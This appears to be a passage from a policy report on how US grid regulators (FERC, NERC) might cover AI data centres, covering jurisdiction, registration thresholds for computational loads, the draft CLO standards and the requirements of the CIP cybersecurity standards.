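FERC might have had more direct power over data centres if it had adopted a proposal from the Secretary of Energy, Chris Wright. In October 2025, Wright used a rarely exercised power to send FERC a draft rule and asked for final action by 30 April 2026. The draft, published in the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy's Direction that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission Initiate Rulemaking* (2025) and numbered RM26-4 by FERC, would have standardised how new loads above 20 MW connect directly to the transmission system. It was meant to connect AI data centres and factories faster, and its principles on deposits, studies and upgrade costs did not concern cybersecurity. But if FERC could set connection terms itself, it could more easily put security conditions into an agreement that the data centre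 signed.

Wright acknowledged that FERC had not historically claimed jurisdiction over load connections. The proposal argued mainly by analogy with power plants. In 2003, FERC standardised the terms for connecting large generators because it considered connection a critical part of open access to the transmission system. The Department of Energy reasoned that the same was true of large loads, and added that their connections directly affect wholesale rates. It argued that states would lose no authority, since the rule would not regulate retail sales or the siting of power plants.

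State regulators disagreed. In its *Initial Comments of the National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners* (2025), NARUC argued that connecting a retail customer of any size is part of retail service, which the Act leaves to the states. It pointed out that section 212(h) forbids FERC to order transmission directly to an end user. It also argued, on practical grounds, that state commissions must divide costs fairly among all retail customers and could not do this properly if FERC controlled the terms for a few very large ones. The R Street Institute (2025), a free-market think tank, summed up the proposal as one to "federalize load interconnections".

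Both sides relied on the same Supreme Court case, *New York v. FERC* (2002). The Court held that FERC's authority over interstate transmission does not depend on whether the electricity goes to a reseller or a consumer, which supports the Department of Energy's position. But it also allowed FERC to decline to regulate transmission that utilities sell to retail customers in a single package with electricity, and it recorded FERC's assurances, which NARUC quoted, that states kept control of local service.

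The main question is whether the physical connection is part of the transmission service or part of the retail sale. The comparison with generators only partly answers it, because a generator normally sells its output at wholesale, which FERC regulates in any case, whereas a data centre normally buys at retail, which FERC does not regulate.

On 18 June 2026, FERC ordered all six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify their tariffs or reform them. It claimed exclusive authority over how transmission providers study the effects of serving large loads and how transmission rates recover the cost of upgrades. It left retail terms and the siting and construction of data centres to the states. It avoided deciding whether it has jurisdiction over other aspects of large-load connections, saying it need not do so "at this time".

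*FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules*, a client alert from the law firm White & Case, concludes that FERC expressly declined to assert new jurisdiction over large-load connections. Commissioner Judy Chang hoped this would reassure the states, but Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would use the full extent of its transmission authority "if our hand is forced". FERC also kept the original proceeding open for possible action in regions without such grid operators. A later commission could therefore revive the broader claim to jurisdiction.

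FERC has since enforced the boundary against a grid operator. On 9 October it rejected most of a PJM plan to curtail large loads that did not bring matching new generation, partly because the curtailment rules intruded on state jurisdiction (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). In November the grid operators filed their reforms, and PJM's would study requests from large loads and generators together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). The October decision suggests that FERC would have to present any security condition as a term of reliable transmission, because a general rule for how retail customers run their buildings would face the same objection.

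If the states are right about connections, they have a power of their own. NARUC counted at least 20 states with special tariffs or similar measures for large loads, either approved or pending. These may include financial commitments, minimum contract terms and curtailment rules. A state commission could try to add security requirements for grid-facing systems. But grid disturbances cross state lines, and a developer could choose a state with weaker requirements.

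### Sites and harms at the edge of FERC's authority

An off-grid campus is probably beyond both powers. A site with its own turbines and no grid connection does not use the bulk-power system, and it buys no transmission service to which FERC could attach conditions. Section 201 also leaves to the states facilities that transmit energy "consumed wholly by the transmitter", which describes a company that generates power and carries it to its own servers. NERC could not bring such a site under its standards by redrafting them.

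A grid connection changes the answer, even if the site rarely draws power through it. The Department of Energy gives the example of a 500 MW load beside a 600 MW power plant, which might ask to send 100 MW to the grid and never take any. The plant's owner would own a generator connected to the bulk-power system, so section 215 could apply even if the data centre were not considered a user. FERC has also asked grid operators to charge customers serving such sites for services that keep the grid stable, even if the site withdraws no energy, because the site benefits from that stability. This reasoning would support treating the data centre as a user too. FERC is handling shared sites in PJM in a separate case, which includes its *Order on Rehearing, Clarification, Compliance Filing, and Paper Hearing* (2026).

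It is less clear whether a data centre on a distribution line is a user of the bulk-power system. The line is not part of that system, but most of the electricity it delivers has crossed it. Nelson Mullins regards this as an open question that the July order did not directly address. The Department of Energy's proposal excluded such sites to avoid a conflict with the states. If FERC treated them as users, it would struggle to explain why every shop and house was not one too. FERC might do better to require the local utility, which NERC can already regulate, to study clusters of medium-sized sites and limit their combined effect on the transmission system.

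Theft of model weights falls outside section 215, even at the largest grid-connected campus. Copying the weights does not change the site's power demand or affect how the grid operates. The theft may be a national security disaster, but it is not a cybersecurity incident as section 215 defines the term. FERC could not order a standard against it on the basis of the site's high electricity use alone.

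A reliability standard might protect model weights as a side effect. It might reasonably cover the administrator accounts for the software that schedules large computing jobs, and if those accounts can also reach the weights, securing the accounts protects the weights. But an operator could instead comply by separating the scheduling software from the weights, which would be good for the grid but might leave the weights no safer.

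### Critical infrastructure designation

Designating data centres or AI as critical infrastructure, as some have proposed, would not by itself close these gaps. In American law, critical infrastructure means systems so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety. The designation affects how the government organises its own work, but a further law or rule is needed to require companies to install any security controls.

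The main policy document is National Security Memorandum 22 (NSM-22), the *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (Biden, 2024). It recognises 16 sectors, gives each a lead federal agency, and makes the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) the national coordinator. Information technology is one of the sectors, but data centres and AI do not have their own. The memorandum requires agencies to assess risks and write plans to manage them. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *CISA in the Driver's Seat Over Critical Infrastructure*, CISA must also help identify organisations for a non-public list of "Systemically Important Entities", which the government uses to set priorities. An AI company could be on that list without having any new duty.

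NSM-22 calls for minimum security requirements and reflects the view that voluntary measures have limits, as the water industry's security group WaterISAC notes. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Changes to Critical Infrastructure Requirements*, describes it as creating new obligations for critical infrastructure companies. But President Biden addressed the memorandum to the heads of federal departments, who can impose its minimum requirements on a company only through powers that Congress has given them. CISA has no general power to set security standards for data centres.

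Designation can give an industry a government contact, better access to threat warnings and a higher priority for help after an attack. It can also bring a company within a statute that uses the category, such as the 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents. Sceptics argue that the existing information technology sector may already provide most of these benefits, and that a separate label could add meetings and paperwork without improving security. Some companies also fear that designation is a first step towards regulation.

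That fear helped defeat a broader proposal in 2022. Representative Jim Langevin wanted the government to identify systemically important companies and place security-related duties on them. The House included the idea in its annual defence bill, but banking groups objected that it would duplicate rules they already faced, and Congress left it out of the final law. The Biden administration's 2023 cybersecurity strategy promised to look for gaps in federal authority over cloud companies and to work with Congress to close them.

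NSM-22's current status is uncertain. In March 2025, President Trump ordered a review of critical infrastructure policy that could lead to NSM-22 being revised or replaced. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) rescinded two older directives on the government's own sensitive systems, but the rescission clause does not mention NSM-22. Trump released a Cyber Strategy for America in March 2026, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Defends America's Warfighters and Intelligence Officers* (2026), but a strategy cannot create a legal power that Congress has withheld.

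### Pipelines and chemical plants

An agency can act quickly when it already has the power, as the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) did with pipelines. Until May 2021, the TSA relied on voluntary guidelines. That month, a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a major fuel line to the East Coast for several days. Within three weeks, the TSA ordered operators of critical pipelines to report cyber incidents, and in July it required specific protections.

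TSA could act under existing law. Congress had made it responsible for the security of all forms of transport in 2001, and had allowed it to issue urgent directives without the usual public consultation. Moving this quickly caused problems, and operators complained that the technical requirements were too rigid for their equipment. In 2022 TSA rewrote the requirements to specify outcomes and let companies propose their own methods. It has renewed the directives repeatedly and in November 2024 proposed a permanent rule. No agency has a comparable responsibility for data centres, so an equivalent attack on one would probably lead to advice and hearings before an order.

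Chemical plants are a closer model for AI facilities, because the government regulated them according to what they held. Under the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, which began in 2007, sites with significant quantities of listed chemicals had to report them. The Department of Homeland Security identified the most dangerous sites, reviewed their security plans and inspected them. Its standards covered cybersecurity as well as fences and guards. They also addressed the theft of chemicals that someone could use as weapons elsewhere, even if the plant itself was not damaged. A law on model weights would follow much the same logic, and could apply to a small server hall or an off-grid campus as readily as to a large grid customer.

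Congress had authorised the chemical programme only for limited periods. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate and the authority expired. Inspectors could no longer enforce security plans at roughly 3,200 high-risk sites.

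## Registration: deciding which facilities and companies are covered

Even if section 215 covers data centres, no reliability standard binds a company until NERC has registered it. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) describes registration as identifying the companies that affect reliability and notifying those that must comply. NERC sets the criteria in its Rules of Procedure, FERC approves them for the United States, and regional bodies such as Texas RE do the day-to-day work. Each company registers for particular functions, such as owning a generator or operating transmission lines.

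NERC's exception process leaves some room for judgement in applying the criteria. NERC's general criteria have long allowed a regional body to propose registering a company that falls below a threshold but matters to reliability, or to leave out one that exceeds a threshold but has little effect on reliability. A data centre company could therefore argue about its actual effect on the grid as well as its size.

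NERC's alerts on data centres show how little it can do about facilities that aren't registered. In September 2025 it issued a Level 2 alert, which makes recommendations, after several disturbances in which more than 1,000 MW of large load unexpectedly dropped off the grid. In May 2026 it issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind, on "essential actions" for computational loads. NERC's *Agenda Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026) lists the alert's subjects as modelling, studies, instrumentation, commissioning, operations, protection and control.

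Both alerts went to utilities and other companies already on the registry. According to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026), the recipients had to acknowledge the Level 3 alert by 11 May and report progress by 3 August. The data centres had no duty to answer. A utility could ask a campus operator how its backup power controls were set, but it needed a contract or the operator's goodwill to get a reply.

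### From the April draft to the August draft

On 1 April 2026, NERC proposed a single new category, the Computational Load Entity. According to ERCOT (2026), the grid operator for most of Texas, a customer had to contribute to a combined connected load of at least 20 MW, connect to the bulk power system at a single point at 60 kilovolts (kV) or more, and host at least 1 MW of computing. NERC meant the last requirement to exclude customers with very little computing equipment. But 1 MW is about ten AI racks, so a university or factory that used 20 MW overall could have qualified because of one modest computer hall.

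After receiving comments, NERC revised the proposal on 19 August, replacing the single category with two, the Computational Load Owner and the Computational Load Operator (NERC 2026). It also raised both thresholds. *NERC Computational Load Registration* (2026), by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, points out that the revision moved much of the test into a new definition of a Computational Load Site.

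A site is "one or more buildings, structures, or installations at a single location". It must primarily contain information technology used for software services, AI, cryptocurrency mining or other data centre computing, and receive its power through equipment connected to the bulk power system. The owner or operator must register if the site has a "total connected Load" of at least 50 MW and its supply equipment connects at 100 kV or more, "from one or more points of connection". Walton reported the same two thresholds in October, when the accompanying standards passed their final ballot.

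| Test | NERC draft, April 2026 | NERC draft, August 2026 | Texas, in force since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | 20 MW | 50 MW | 75 MW |
| Voltage | 60 kV | 100 kV | None |
| Computing | At least 1 MW | Site primarily contains computing equipment | None |

The Texas utility commission approved the 75 MW threshold in May 2025 as part of ERCOT's rules, and Senate Bill 6 wrote it into state law the following month. The threshold applies to steelworks as well as data centres. If FERC approves NERC's criteria, a 60 MW data centre on a high-voltage line in Texas would have to register with NERC even though state law would not treat it as a large load.

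MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States, has proposed a third approach. It would define a large load as one above 50 MW, and a computational load as a large load with at least 25 MW of demand from information technology equipment (Howland, 2026, *Large loads face reliability requirements under MISO proposal*). A fixed number is easier to apply than NERC's word "primarily". For example, a 500 MW chemical works containing a 60 MW computer hall would be a computational load under MISO's definition. It might not be one under NERC's, because most of the location is a chemical works, unless NERC treats the hall as a separate site.

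### How much load the thresholds cover

NERC based the August threshold partly on an estimate of coverage that combines data from its alerts with a commercial database from the company Aterio. According to Brinckman, active data centres account for 41,827 MW, and new load by the end of 2027 would add 37,675 MW, for a total of 79,502 MW.

| Threshold | Load covered | Share of total | Load left out |
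|---|---|---|---|
| 50 MW | 68,228 MW | 86% | 11,274 MW |
| 75 MW | 63,960 MW | 80% | 15,542 MW |

A 50 MW threshold covers 4,268 MW more load than a 75 MW threshold. If that load consists entirely of sites between 50 and 75 MW, there are roughly 57 to 85 of them. Registering that many extra sites seems a modest burden for NERC's regional bodies but a larger one for the companies, which would each need staff who understand the standards. Brinckman gives no comparable figure for the April draft, so it is unclear how much load NERC excluded by raising the threshold from 20 to 50 MW.

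These percentages measure electricity, and the share of facilities covered is probably much lower. One campus with New Carlisle's estimated peak of 1,240 MW counts for about as much as 25 sites of 50 MW. Nearly half of the total is new load, and the new campuses tend to be large, so if many are finished late, the covered share will be lower than 86 per cent.

A 50 MW threshold leaves out about three times as much load as dropped off the grid in Virginia in July 2026. The excluded sites are presumably scattered across the country, so a single line fault could not disconnect them all. But an intruder could disconnect many small sites at once, wherever they are, if they relied on the same supplier for remote maintenance. A threshold chosen to control accidents may therefore be too high for a security rule, even if that rule is also meant to prevent grid disturbances.

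### From FERC's order to the November filing

NERC had planned since March to file its first standards and registry criteria by the end of 2026. On 16 July, FERC ordered it to do so, wanting "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines". For the registry criteria, FERC relied on section 215(f), which covers NERC's own rules. Willkie notes that FERC did not prescribe a size threshold, so the 50 MW figure is NERC's choice. FERC could still send it back.

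The large Virginia load loss came six days after the order. On 13 August, NERC's chief executive, Jim Robb, cited it in a letter asking the heads of energy companies to stress the urgency of passing the proposals on the first ballot. The drafts appeared on 19 August, and anyone who wanted to vote had to join the ballot pool by 3 September. Ampyx Cyber warned that companies that missed this deadline could not vote, even if they submitted good written comments. Data centre companies, many of them new to NERC's procedures, therefore had about two weeks to learn how voting worked and enrol.

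According to NERC's *Standards Announcement Project 2026-02 Computational Loads* (2026), the industry voted in an initial ballot from 9 to 18 September on the three new standards, changes to two existing ones, and the plans for putting them into effect. NERC did not put the registry criteria, which determine which companies would have to register, to a vote and only invited comments on them.

The standards went to NERC's board after the final ballot, according to *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot* (Patel, 15 October 2026). NERC filed with FERC in November, at least a month before the deadline. Brinckman's August timetable put FERC's approval in the first quarter of 2027. Until FERC gives that approval, no data centre company has to register as a computational load owner or operator. The duties may then start at different times, because there are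 three separate implementation plans.

NERC has extended its registry before. *NERC Advances Inverter-Based Resource Registration With FERC Petition*, by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes how NERC added certain smaller generators that connect to the grid through power electronics, such as solar farms and batteries. It did this by widening the existing categories of generator owner and operator, to which many standards already applied. The new data centre categories come with no existing duties.

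### What the three standards require

ERCOT's Eric Meier gives the fullest account of the August drafts in his presentation *NERC Computational Load Update* (2026). The drafters reused the wording of existing standards where they could and left out technical details that were still changing or might differ by region.

The first standard, CLO-001, covers connection studies and modelling. Grid planners must study how a new computing site would affect the network, and repeat the study after a major change. The site's owner must cooperate and supply data for computer models of the grid. The data include the settings that determine when the site disconnects and how it recovers, the share of its load that comes from computing equipment, and how that equipment is likely to behave. The owner must update the data at least every 13 months and document that the model's settings match the installed equipment.

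Under CLO-002, which covers operations, owners and operators must give grid operators the data they need to monitor the network, and owners must follow the grid operators' operating instructions. The site's operator and the grid operator must be able to speak to each other and must detect any failure of that link. The site's staff also need training in spoken, person-to-person instructions.

Under CLO-003, owners must record when the circuit breakers on their equipment operate. Whoever owns the main transformer, whether the site's owner or a utility, must install devices that record faults and longer disturbances on the transformer's high-voltage side. If a recorder breaks, its owner must restore it under a corrective plan. The site's owner must also establish a process for developing new or revised settings for its electrical protection.

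Meier's fuller summary confirms that the drafts contain no cybersecurity duty. NERC is unlikely to have added one before November, because the drafters wanted to limit the first round to established procedures and NERC's large-load group had sent its security proposal to a separate working group.

Several of the duties nevertheless touch on security. The rule on protection settings covers how engineers develop those settings, but apparently not who can log in and change them. The recorders would show investigators when a breaker opened, but not whether an intruder had opened it. The modelling data would help an attacker, because anyone who obtained the disconnection settings of many sites would know which voltage sags would make those sites disconnect.

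An attacker might also phone a site, pose as a grid operator and persuade staff to shed hundreds of megawatts without breaking into any computer. Meier does not mention any requirement to check a caller's identity. Calling back on a known number would make impersonation harder, and NERC could require this without extending the full CIP standards to data centres.

### Split campuses, shared buildings and distributed training

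The August definition largely prevents a developer from avoiding registration by dividing a campus into buildings of 45 MW each. Ten such buildings at a single location form one 450 MW site, even if they have separate power lines, because the criterion allows for "one or more points of connection". The April draft was easier to avoid because it referred to a single connection point. The 45 MW figure might also understate each building's load, since the industry often describes a building by the capacity of its computers alone. If cooling and other equipment added a fifth, each building would draw 54 MW and exceed the threshold by itself, provided that "total connected Load" includes that equipment.

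The result is less certain if ten companies each own one building in the same business park. NERC could treat the buildings as one site with ten owners, or as ten sites that are each too small to be covered. The second reading would leave a large gap in places like northern Virginia. In Willkie's account of the July 2024 event, the 1,500 MW loss was spread over 60 points and 25 substations, an average of 25 MW per point and 60 MW per substation. Those averages include only the load that dropped off, but they show how a cluster can be above or below 50 MW depending on where the boundary is drawn.

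NERC's large-load group plans to propose a standard that would require studies of how clusters of computing sites disconnect and reconnect. Utilities and grid planners could do those studies without NERC registering every small building, but the operators of those buildings would still have no duty to secure their own controls.

If a landlord has ten tenants in one building, each using 10 MW, the site's load is 100 MW and it qualifies. The landlord is the Owner if it "owns and maintains" the site, and the Operator if it runs it. The tenants own their servers but not the site, so they probably do not have to register. But if the lease requires a tenant to maintain the building, the definition of Owner, read literally, would fit neither the landlord nor that tenant. NERC could fix this by writing "owns or maintains", although it might then have to decide which of the two was responsible for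 each duty.

Under CLO-001, the landlord would also have to report how the computers are likely to behave, which it may not know because only the tenants can say whether they plan to train models or host websites. If a grid operator orders a reduction in demand, the landlord must either persuade the tenants to pause their work or cut their power. Landlords will therefore need new lease terms that oblige tenants to share information and follow instructions. They would need similar terms to meet a security duty wherever a tenant's software could switch a large part of the building's load.

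The third case is an AI developer that trains one model on computers at several sites. If four 40 MW sites train a model together, the training software controls 160 MW, but none of the sites has to register. Losing all four at once would have little effect on the grid as a whole. At the earlier estimate of 4,100 MW per 0.1 Hz, it would raise the Eastern Interconnection's frequency by about 0.004 Hz. Losing three one-gigawatt sites would raise it by about 0.07 Hz, close to what happened in July 2026.

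Each of those larger sites would have to register separately. Each owner would describe its site's expected behaviour to the local planner, so the data for the three sites might go to different planners. Meier's summary lists no requirement to report that a single piece of software can pause all three. The developer knows this, but if it rents the computers it may be neither an owner nor an operator. A short duty to declare shared control across sites would close this gap, and the declaration could easily be added to the modelling data that CLO-001 already requires.

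### Megawatts and other yardsticks

Megawatts are also a lasting measure for a rule about the grid, though rules about other harms need a different measure. A 50 MW loss will have much the same effect on the grid in ten years, whatever chips the site contains.

| Yardstick | Harm it tracks best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Demand of one site | Frequency disturbance | Misses small sites that act together |
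| Combined demand of a local cluster | Voltage disturbance | Changes whenever a neighbour builds |
| Computing capacity | Sabotage of large training runs | Misses small computers that hold copied models |
| Dependent customers | Loss of essential services | Hard to trace through chains of contracts |
| Possession of particular model weights | Theft of those models | Requires a decision on which models matter |

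Computing capacity can identify the sites where a developer could train a leading AI model. A 50 MW site, for example, can run at most about 30,000 chips, assuming that each rack of 72 chips draws at least 100 kilowatts and that cooling and other equipment add a fifth to the power needed. But a threshold set that high would miss smaller sites that hold copies of the finished model, each of which may fit in a single rack. It would also need regular revision, because chips get faster each year and fewer are needed for the same amount of computing.

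For essential services, a regulator needs to know both how many customers a facility has and how quickly they could move elsewhere. A colocation landlord usually cannot say how quickly they could move, because a hospital's contract may be with a software company that rents from a cloud provider, which rents from the landlord. The regulator would have to ask the hospital or the software company.

A registry meant to prevent model theft would work better if it listed AI developers rather than buildings. A developer can copy its model weights to another site within hours, much faster than any regulator could register the new location. If the developer were registered, its security duties could apply wherever it stored the weights, and it could keep a current list of those sites for inspectors. NERC already registers companies by function, but Congress would have to authorise a function for AI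 developers.

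## How electricity-sector security standards are written and what they require

Registration determines which companies must comply with the reliability standards, which set out their duties. The companies that will have to comply do much of the drafting and then vote on the standards.

### From request to enforcement

Anyone can ask NERC for a new standard by submitting a standard authorization request, which describes a problem and the scope of a possible rule. If NERC's Standards Committee accepts the request, a drafting team, mostly utility engineers and compliance staff, writes a draft and publishes it for comment. A pool of voters then votes on the draft. NERC sorts the voters into segments, such as transmission owners, generators and large electricity customers, and weights their votes so that a segment with many members cannot outvote the rest. Under NERC's long-standing rules, a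 standard passes if at least three-quarters of the pool takes part and two-thirds of the weighted vote is in favour. NERC's board must adopt the standard before FERC considers it. FERC can approve a standard or send it back, but it cannot rewrite the text.

CIP-015, the newest CIP standard, began in January 2023, when FERC ordered NERC to require internal network security monitoring. This means recording the traffic between machines inside the protected network and looking for unusual activity. The earlier standards concentrated on keeping intruders out of a control network. If someone got in with a stolen password or through a trusted supplier's account, the utility had no duty to monitor what they did inside. The dates below come from FERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2025), except those from 2026 onwards, which come from Ampyx Cyber's *The FERC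 Order and the Real Compliance Timeline* (2026).

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 19 January 2023 | FERC orders NERC to write a standard |
| 24 June 2024 | NERC files CIP-015-1, after drafting, industry ballots and board adoption |
| 19 September 2024 | FERC proposes to approve it and to require a wider version |
| 2 July 2025 | The Federal Register carries FERC's approval and its order for the wider version |
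| June 2026 | NERC files the wider version, CIP-015-2 |
| 10 August 2026 | FERC approves CIP-015-2 |
| 1 October 2028 | Monitoring duties begin at control centres |
| 1 October 2029 | CIP-015-2 takes over and adds the control centres' access-control systems |
| 1 October 2030 | Duties begin at other medium-impact sites, such as large substations |
| 1 October 2031 | Duties extend to the access-control systems for those sites |

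NERC took 17 months to produce the standard, and FERC took about another year to approve it. The longest stage follows approval, when utilities have more than three years to prepare before the first duties begin. The last duties begin more than eight and a half years after FERC's original order. Approving CIP-015-2 sooner would not have shortened the schedule, because NERC had tied its start date to that of CIP-015-1.

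NERC had to widen the requirement because its first draft covered less than FERC had asked for. FERC wanted monitoring across the "CIP-networked environment", a term it had not defined. NERC required monitoring only inside the electronic security perimeter, the logical border around the control computers. This excluded systems outside the perimeter that control logins and door access. FERC objected that an intruder who took over one of those systems could enter the perimeter by posing as an authorised user.

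Five utility trade groups opposed the extension. They argued that money, equipment and trained staff were limited, and that additional monitoring tools would produce so many false alarms that analysts would stop paying attention. They wanted NERC to study the question after the first version was in force. NERC supported the extension but asked FERC to say exactly which networks it meant. FERC then clarified this and ordered the extension.

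This episode partly supports both defenders and critics of the process. People who run control networks noticed that FERC's wording was unclear, and the resulting definition makes clear that the duty does not cover a utility's entire network. The trade groups also had a reasonable point that an intruder can do less harm with a system that only records logins than with one that grants them. But the industry's narrower draft led to a second round of rulemaking, and control centres will not have to monitor their access systems until a year after the rest of their protected networks. NERC's stated reason for the draft was that utilities should spend limited resources on their most critical networks first. It is hard to know how much the prospect of a vote influenced it.

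The industry cannot easily veto a standard that FERC has ordered, because NERC's rules give its board special powers to proceed if the industry votes it down. FERC has so far not ordered a security standard for data centres, so the industry would have more control over one.

CIP-002-8, which revises the test for deciding how much protection a control system needs, has taken even longer. NERC's *CIP-002-8* (2024) lists a request in March 2016 and an initial ballot in September 2023. The board adopted the standard in December 2024, and FERC approved it in March 2026. It should take effect on 1 April 2028, 12 years after the request, because its start depends on a package of standards that takes effect that day, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). Some of the delay produced useful evidence, because NERC tested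 a new threshold for transmission control centres on 22 companies under a range of power-flow conditions, according to FERC's *North American Electric Reliability Corporation; Order Approving Reliability Standard CIP-002-8* (2026).

The computational-load standards show that NERC can work much faster. The first ballot opened in September 2026, less than two months after FERC's order. But the drafters kept to established procedures and left out cybersecurity.

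### High, medium and low impact

The CIP standards protect what NERC calls BES Cyber Systems. BES stands for bulk electric system, which is roughly the power plants and lines connected at 100 kV or more. A computer counts as part of a BES Cyber System if its failure or misuse when the grid needed it would, within 15 minutes, harm equipment that the grid's reliable operation depends on. The definition, quoted in Tom Alrich's *The power industry needs a new path to the cloud*, ignores redundancy, so having a backup does not exempt a computer. Software that opens circuit breakers meets the definition, while a database for planning next year's maintenance does not.

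The company then rates each system as high, medium or low impact. The main thresholds in NERC's *CIP-002-8* are as follows.

| Rating | Where the systems are, or what they control |
|---|---|
| High | Control centres of reliability coordinators, which oversee the grid across a wide area; control centres that balance supply and demand for at least 3,000 MW of generation; control centres for certain critical plants and substations |
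| Medium | Plants of at least 1,500 MW; transmission equipment at 500 kV or more; control centres for at least 1,500 MW of generation; automatic systems that can disconnect at least 300 MW of customers in a grid emergency |
| Low | All other control centres, substations and plants in the bulk electric system |

Transmission control centres are rated on a points system. Each line between 200 and 299 kV, for example, scores 700 points, and a centre with more than 6,000 points is rated medium. A centre with only these lines therefore needs at least nine to be rated medium, although some centres that mainly serve local customers can leave lines out of the count.

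Suppose a company runs five wind farms of 350 MW each, all in the Eastern Interconnection, from one control room. The room is a control centre because its staff operate generation at more than one location in real time. Its software meets the 15-minute test because a false command could stop the turbines almost at once. The farms total 1,750 MW, which is above the 1,500 MW threshold for a medium rating. Power Magazine identifies this threshold, which is also in the version now in force, as the critical criterion for most generation control facilities. The rating would be high only if the room controlled a plant that reached 1,500 MW by itself or that grid planners had identified as essential.

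One of the 350 MW farms, considered alone, is rated low-impact. Its local controller also passes the 15-minute test, but the farm is far below 1,500 MW and, we assume, no planner has designated it as essential. The same turbines are therefore controlled by a medium-impact system in the control room and a low-impact system on site.

For a large plant, the 1,500 MW criterion covers only shared systems that could affect that much generation within 15 minutes. If a 2,000 MW plant gave each of its four 500 MW units independent controls, none of those control systems would meet the criterion. This rewards a design that limits the damage one compromised system can do. But if the controllers are identical, an intruder who found a flaw in one could probably exploit it in the other three.

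Of these criteria, the 300 MW threshold comes closest to the risk at a data centre, because it concerns a sudden loss of demand. Demand from data centres in Virginia fell by more than 12 times that amount in July 2026. The criterion covers only official emergency programmes for disconnecting customers, so it does not apply to data centres' backup-power controls. But it shows that NERC already considers some systems that can remove 300 MW of demand important enough for more than the minimum protection.

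### What the standards require

Most CIP standards apply only to high- and medium-impact systems, while CIP-003 contains most of the duties for low-impact ones. If the wind company's control centre has just reached medium impact, it faces many new obligations.

CIP-003 requires the company to name a senior manager who is responsible for compliance and who approves its security policies at least every 15 months. Under CIP-004, the company must train employees and contractors and check their criminal records for the past seven years before giving them access to important systems. If it dismisses someone, it must remove their physical and remote access within 24 hours.

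CIP-005 requires an electronic security perimeter around the control network. Traffic from outside must pass through a controlled access point, and the company needs a reason for each kind of connection it permits. Remote users must connect through an intermediate system and use multi-factor authentication, as already described for a supplier's technician. CIP-006 covers physical access. A medium-impact site generally needs at least one entry control, such as a card reader, while a high-impact site needs two different ones, such as a card and a fingerprint. Visitors need an escort.

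Under CIP-007, the company must check for new security patches at least every 35 days. It then has 35 days to install a relevant patch or write a plan to reduce the risk in some other way. CIP-010 requires a record of each system's approved configuration, including its software and open network ports, so that staff can recognise unauthorised changes. CIP-009 requires a recovery plan and backups, and control centres must test their plans at least every 15 months. CIP-008 covers incident response and reporting.

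CIP-011 requires the company to protect information that would help an attacker, such as network diagrams, and to wipe equipment before disposing of it. CIP-012 requires it to protect live operational data sent between control centres. CIP-013 requires a plan for supply-chain risks in new purchases. The plan must address how suppliers will report security incidents and how the company will verify that software is genuine, but the company does not have to renegotiate existing contracts.

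The wind company would have no duties under CIP-014, which covers physical attacks on major transmission substations and the control centres that operate them. The owner of a qualifying substation must assess whether its loss could destabilise the grid, have an independent party check the assessment, and protect the site if so. CIP-015 adds a requirement to monitor activity inside networks from 2028.

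A low-impact site owes much less than a high-impact control centre.

| Subject | High impact | Low impact |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Every high-impact system | Each site that contains low-impact systems, but no list of the systems |
| Staff | Background checks, and training before access | Security reminders at least every 15 months |
| Remote access | Intermediate system, encryption and multi-factor authentication | Ways to see and disable suppliers' sessions |
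| Doors | Two different access controls | Access according to need |
| Patches | Checks every 35 days | No schedule |
| Recovery | A tested plan for restoring systems | An incident response plan only |
| Internal monitoring | From October 2028 | None |

If a supplier announces a serious flaw in one model of controller, a company with dozens of low-impact sites and no equipment inventory may not know which sites use it. ReliabilityFirst's *CIP low impact from the ground up* confirms that the current version of CIP-002 requires companies to identify only the sites, not the equipment at them.

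Ghosh, a compliance specialist at the engineering firm Black & Veatch, warns that "low impact" describes how well the grid could cope with losing a plant, not the plant's cyber risk. The rating also assumes that sites fail one at a time. NERC's *Low Impact Criteria Review Report* (2022) examined the risk of an intruder attacking many small sites at once, and its recommendations led to CIP-003-11, which FERC approved in March 2026. Once it takes effect, companies will have to authenticate users who connect remotely to low-impact sites, protect those users' login details in transit and detect malicious traffic to and from the sites.

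Two individuals objected that detecting an intruder achieves little if nobody has to respond. One wanted deadlines for response, and the other wanted regional centres that could help small utilities. FERC declined to add these requirements because companies already need incident response plans for low-impact systems, but it encouraged NERC to cover response times in future guidance. The objection still seems justified, because an intruder could remain in place for weeks under a plan without a deadline.

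### Deadlines and objectives

A FERC notice on OMB.report describes the CIP standards as "results-based" and says they do not specify a technology or method. This is true of many of the controls, but some requirements are very specific about timing.

Under a prescriptive requirement in CIP-002-8, a company must review its list of rated systems at least once every 15 months, even if the list is empty. A review in month 16 is a violation of the lowest severity, and one after month 18 is a violation of the highest. An auditor can establish the violation and its severity by comparing two dates. A company that reviewed an unchanged list four months late would fail this test, but a careless review completed on time would pass.

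CIP-015-1 is an objective-based standard. It requires utilities to have processes for detecting and evaluating unusual activity, keeping the relevant data, and protecting that data from deletion or alteration. Each utility can choose its own tools and decide what normal traffic looks like on its network. This flexibility is valuable because a substation's traffic is much more regular than an office's. But a utility and its auditor can disagree about whether a method is good enough, and the utility may not learn until the audit that its choice was inadequate.

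A data centre standard would probably need both fixed deadlines and objectives. A fixed deadline suits a routine task such as removing a former employee's access, because the same rule works at every site. An objective is better for detecting unusual commands to cooling and backup-power equipment, which varies between sites and changes quickly.

### The CIP Roadmap

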